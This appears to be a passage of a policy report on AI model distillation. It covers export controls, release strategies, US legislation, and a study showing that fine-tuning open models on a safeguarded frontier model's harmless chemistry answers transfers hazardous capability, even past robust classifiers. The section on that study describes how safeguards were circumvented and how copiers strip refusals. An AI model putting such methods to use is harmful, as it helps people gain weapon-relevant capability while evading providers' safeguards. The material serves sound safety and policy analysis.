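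Securing the weights file is a separate problem, which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues studied in a report for the research organisation RAND. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by a co-author's company, says the report identifies 38 ways to attack a developer and defines five levels of security, against attackers from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states. A later RAND report covers the ideas behind a model's training, which are harder to protect than weights because they are not all in one place. But even perfect security at the data centre doesn't stop distillation, because the provider deliberately sends answers to users.

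### Which aims survive a copy?

Providers keep weights on a server partly so that they can monitor how people use the model. They may notice a copier collecting answers, but a student model trained on those answers runs on the copier's own machines, where providers cannot monitor its use.

An API also lets a provider close an account or withdraw an ability that turns out to be dangerous, whereas nobody can recall a published file. These measures affect only future answers, so a student model that has already learned an ability keeps it. But a copier who loses access can't train the student on the model's later versions.

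Regional limits are more fragile. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, but resellers have provided access anyway. Even a limit that stopped almost every copier could fail if one that got through published its student's weights. According to an analysis cited in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, a few Chinese laboratories extract capabilities, and others adopt them through open-weight releases and published techniques. CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (2026) reports a White House official's claim that Moonshot AI distilled Fable to build Kimi K3, an open-weight model. If that disputed claim is true, any ability that Moonshot took from Fable is now available to everyone, including people Anthropic has banned.

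API-only access still protects some of the provider's commercial advantage. Someone who stole the weights would have the whole model at once, including its rarest abilities, while someone who copies it through its outputs usually gets a worse model. The provider therefore has a lead rather than a monopoly. IAPS's policy memo *AI Distillation Attacks* cites a UK government estimate from spring 2026 that leading Chinese open-weight models were about eight months behind the American frontier. The government also estimated that frontier capabilities were doubling every four months, which makes the gap two doublings. This is the total gap, and chips, research and staff also contribute to it.

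An API provider may gain some time by tightening its defences against distillation. Z.AI (Zhipu) planned to release its flagship model GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but missed the date. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that one person familiar with the matter blamed this partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. If that is right, the model depended to some extent on answers from American models, and losing them delayed the release but did not cancel it. However, this is one anonymous account, and the same person expected new limits on chips to delay the launch further. Z.AI did release another model that week, GLM-5.4, which was built on an older model. The company said that a new design let it match models about three or four times its size.

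### Do the safeguards pass to the student?

A provider usually trains its model to refuse dangerous requests and runs separate classifiers that block harmful inputs and outputs. The classifiers stay on the server, so a student model trained on the outputs doesn't acquire them. The student can learn to refuse if its training data includes refusals, but a copier can delete those examples. The Center for Data Innovation warns that a distilled model may gain a frontier system's capabilities without its guardrails.

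*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) used hazardous chemistry to test whether a student model trained only on a teacher model's harmless answers remains harmless. One might expect it to, because deleting the teacher's refusals doesn't supply the information they withheld.

The researchers first removed every topic that might directly help someone make a weapon, so that any gain would come from harmless material. They then had a frontier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answer about 5,000 harmless questions from a neighbouring field, and trained four open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters on the answers. Other people had already altered these open models so that they never refused a request. The researchers gave each trained model eight dangerous tasks and had another language model grade the resulting written instructions.

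They reported how much of the gap between the open model and the frontier model the training had closed:

share of gap closed = (student − open model) / (frontier model − open model).

For this comparison, the researchers scored a version of the frontier model whose safeguards they had bypassed. If, for example, the open model scores 1, the frontier model 3 and the student 1.8, the training has closed 0.8/2 = 40% of the gap.

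Training on the frontier model's answers closed 38.8% of the gap for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and 24.7% for one with 8 billion. Two controls showed that the frontier model's answers mattered. Training on chemistry textbooks or on the open model's own answers gave a small gain or made the model worse, even though the textbooks contained more text than the frontier model's answers.

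Further tests on the larger Llama model show what the gain depends on. All percentages use Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score as the upper end of the gap.

| Training material | Teacher | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless answers from more distant sciences | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7–17% |
| Harmless answers from the neighbouring field | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34–39% |
| Harmless answers from the neighbouring field | Claude 4 Opus | 71% |
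| Harmful answers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51% |

The answers from distant sciences had about the same style and length as the others, so imitation of style doesn't explain most of the gain. The student seems to have learned general skill in the field, which it could also apply to the dangerous tasks.

Stronger filters did not solve the problem. Kaunismaa and colleagues also tested a version of Claude with classifiers that had withstood thousands of hours of attempts to bypass them. The classifiers blocked the original method by refusing 99.92% of its harmless questions, but this also made the model useless to legitimate chemists. The researchers then obtained about 4,000 answers to other harmless questions that required similar knowledge. These answers closed 49.0% of the gap, compared with 47.2% for answers from a similar model without the classifiers.

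This experiment measures an effect that Anthropic has reported without figures, but its results have limits. Nobody tested the instructions in a laboratory. A single wrong detail can ruin a procedure in this field, so closing 39% of a gap in scores does not mean succeeding 39% as often. The grader agreed with human experts on 88% of their comparisons, but when the researchers planted mistakes in good answers, it lowered the score only about half the time. The study also covers only one kind of danger. And because the open models already never refused, it could measure gains in knowledge but not a loss of refusals.

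### What refusals still hold back

The same results give a provider some reason to keep refusing harmful requests. With the same teacher, harmless answers closed 33.7% of the gap, while harmful ones closed 50.9%. A student also can't copy a particular fact, such as an entry in Tang and Yang's invented tables, from an answer the teacher never gave. Refusals therefore protect a dangerous task better when it depends on a few unpublished details than when it mainly requires general competence.

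Copies have also performed worse than their teacher models. Even the student model trained on Claude 4 Opus's outputs scored lower on average than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although it did better on some tasks. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that the copies do not reproduce the full capabilities of the American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

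A student model that lags behind its teacher is safe only if it stays below the dangerous level of capability. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 50. If the teacher scores 60 and the student 45, only the teacher needs guarding. If the next teacher scores 90 and its student 65, both are dangerous, even though the student is now further behind. Kaunismaa and colleagues make the same point about frontier models that far exceed a threshold. They found that the same open model improved more with each new teacher from Anthropic and OpenAI, so a safety test of an open model can go out of date even if the model itself doesn't change.

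Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest two measures, though they consider neither perfect. The provider can restrict advanced scientific help to vetted customers, and the developer of an open model can test, before release, how much the model improves after training on a frontier model's answers.

### Four ways to release a model

Each way of releasing a model gives outsiders different material to learn from.

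| Release | What outsiders can learn from | What the provider can still control |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | The weights themselves, and all logits for any input | Nothing about copies that people have downloaded |
| General API | Answers to any prompt that the safeguards allow | Prices, quotas, accounts and the detail of the output |
| Vetted customers only | The same kind of answers, if a customer leaks them or loses control of its account | All of the above, plus who gets access in the first place |
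| Internal use only | Publications, departing staff and anything that intruders steal | All access, as long as security holds |

The first step, from open weights to an API, does the most to prevent exact copying and keep the owner in control. When the weights are open, anyone can copy the model without extracting it, and the owner can't stop people from retraining it to remove its refusals. A model that starts from the same weights and is trained on the original's output may even pick up traits that aren't mentioned in that output.

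Limiting access to vetted customers does more to prevent distillation than offering a general API. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could use its unusual hacking ability to secure their software. A provider that knows each customer doesn't have to infer from the queries alone who is copying. Large numbers of requests also stand out more among a few known organisations. But one careless or dishonest customer could still leak a useful set of answers.

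Restricted access of this kind gives defenders time to repair their software before rivals have a similar model. Any repairs they make in that time still help after the lead has gone. In June 2026 Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, so the most restrictive stage lasted only about two months.

If a company keeps a model internal, outsiders can't query it. But the company also can't earn money by selling access, and other people can't use or examine the model. Some of the model's ability may still get out if the company uses it to train products it sells. Secrecy also can't stop a rival from developing the same ability independently.

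Restricting access also leaves more decisions to the provider, which may have commercial reasons for its choices. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules. He adds that publishing weights gives each user the freedom to use a model, but no say over what others do with it. He proposes that researchers send the developer a tool for analysing the model. The developer would run it and return the results. He also asks how much detail a developer could return without helping someone to rebuild the model. The attack on the last layer used only logits, which suggests that the answer depends on details that look harmless at first.

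### Contracts, a memorandum and a bill

Technical measures threaten a copier with little more than the loss of an account, so providers and governments have looked for other deterrents. Terms of service that restrict training on outputs bind only the people who accept them, and a company operating abroad under false names is hard to sue. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, points out that it is also hard to stop companies from buying records of other people's conversations. The Center for Data Innovation thinks two existing US laws, on computer fraud and trade secrets, are probably not enough against large copying campaigns.

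The White House committed in memorandum NSTM-4, which Kratsios signed on April 23, 2026, to tell AI companies about the methods and people behind foreign campaigns, help the companies coordinate, and develop good defensive practice with them. On punishment, it promised only to "explore a range of measures", as quoted by Just Security. It also recognised that distillation has legitimate uses, including developing open models.

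Even American companies have shared little information with each other about distillation, according to an April report cited by Just Security, because they were unsure what antitrust law allows competitors to discuss. Just Security proposes that antitrust authorities issue a statement like their 2014 one, which said that antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information.

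Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the main bill on the subject in the U.S. Congress, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, on April 15. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it a week later by 43 votes to 0. Under the bill:

1. The executive branch would have 180 days to determine which foreign entities of concern had carried out extraction attacks or supplied fraudulent accounts.
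2. It would publish a list of the attackers and report to Congress, with annual updates for three years.
3. A committee of officials would vote on adding them to the Entity List, a trade blacklist whose members can't receive controlled American goods without a licence.
4. The president could also freeze their property but would not have to.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that carrying out the bill would cost $35 million by 2031. Just Security values the bill's assessment because it could show how important distillation is to each Chinese laboratory. Just Security also defends leaving sanctions to the president's discretion, because a copier has a reason to stop if the president can withdraw the threat.

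So far the government has mostly not used such threats. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List in June 2026, but the administration delayed to avoid friction with Beijing. By mid-October it had listed no Chinese developer of open models over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). China had threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models. In mid-November *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass Huizenga's bill.

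A newer House bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would direct NIST to write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but would impose no sanctions. According to CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026), NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that open models depend on.

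### Does distillation undermine chip controls?

The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China because training a frontier model takes enormous computing power. The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) calls distillation a loophole in these controls. A Chinese company that can't run a large experiment itself can buy answers from an American model whose developer has already run it, and so gets some of the results without importing the chips. Seth (2026) reports in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that Anthropic has used this argument to call for tighter export controls.

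Pat Harrigan, a sponsor of the AI Cyber Defense Act, thinks copying could be a deliberate strategy. He told CyberScoop that rivals could stay six to 12 months behind for "5 to 10% of the spend", save their resources and overtake American companies when the market falters. He gave no source for the percentages. It is also doubtful that rivals could overtake by copying alone, because a developer that has caught up has no stronger model to copy. It would then need the research ability and computing power that it had avoided paying for.

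Anyone who copies a model through distillation still needs chips to train the student, run reinforcement learning afterwards and serve customers. IAPS, which agrees that distillation undermines chip controls, says that DeepSeek's V4 model reportedly used Nvidia's most advanced chips and probably relied on distillation as well. If distillation and advanced chips work together, the distillation loophole is a reason to keep chip controls, and perhaps to tighten them, rather than evidence that they have failed.

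IAPS criticised NSTM-4 for not mentioning chips that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved against that practice by limiting sales to third-party data centres (CyberScoop, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). The Business Times reports that the rule took effect on November 19. If Moonshot loses all its overseas computing, it expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more. This suggests that computing power remains a serious constraint even for a company accused of large-scale distillation.

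Stronger measures would also affect people who copy nothing covertly. Distillation is a standard research method, and many experiments on defences train student models on commercial models' answers. 何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, reports concerns that Huizenga's bill relies too heavily on breaches of terms of service. These private contracts differ between companies and can change at any time, so a provider could in effect change what counts as an attack by rewriting its terms. Critics would instead define an attack as deliberate account fraud combined with the systematic extraction of capabilities. They also want explicit protection for open-source development and safety research, and a public summary of the evidence against each company on the list.

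The bill's sanctions target foreign entities, so an American university would not face them directly, but they could still burden American companies. According to Just Security, cloud providers would have to screen customers for links to listed laboratories, and firms that have built products on Chinese open models would face hard legal questions if the government froze those laboratories' property. Model providers' own claim to their outputs is also contested, because writers, artists and news organisations are suing them for training on their work without permission.
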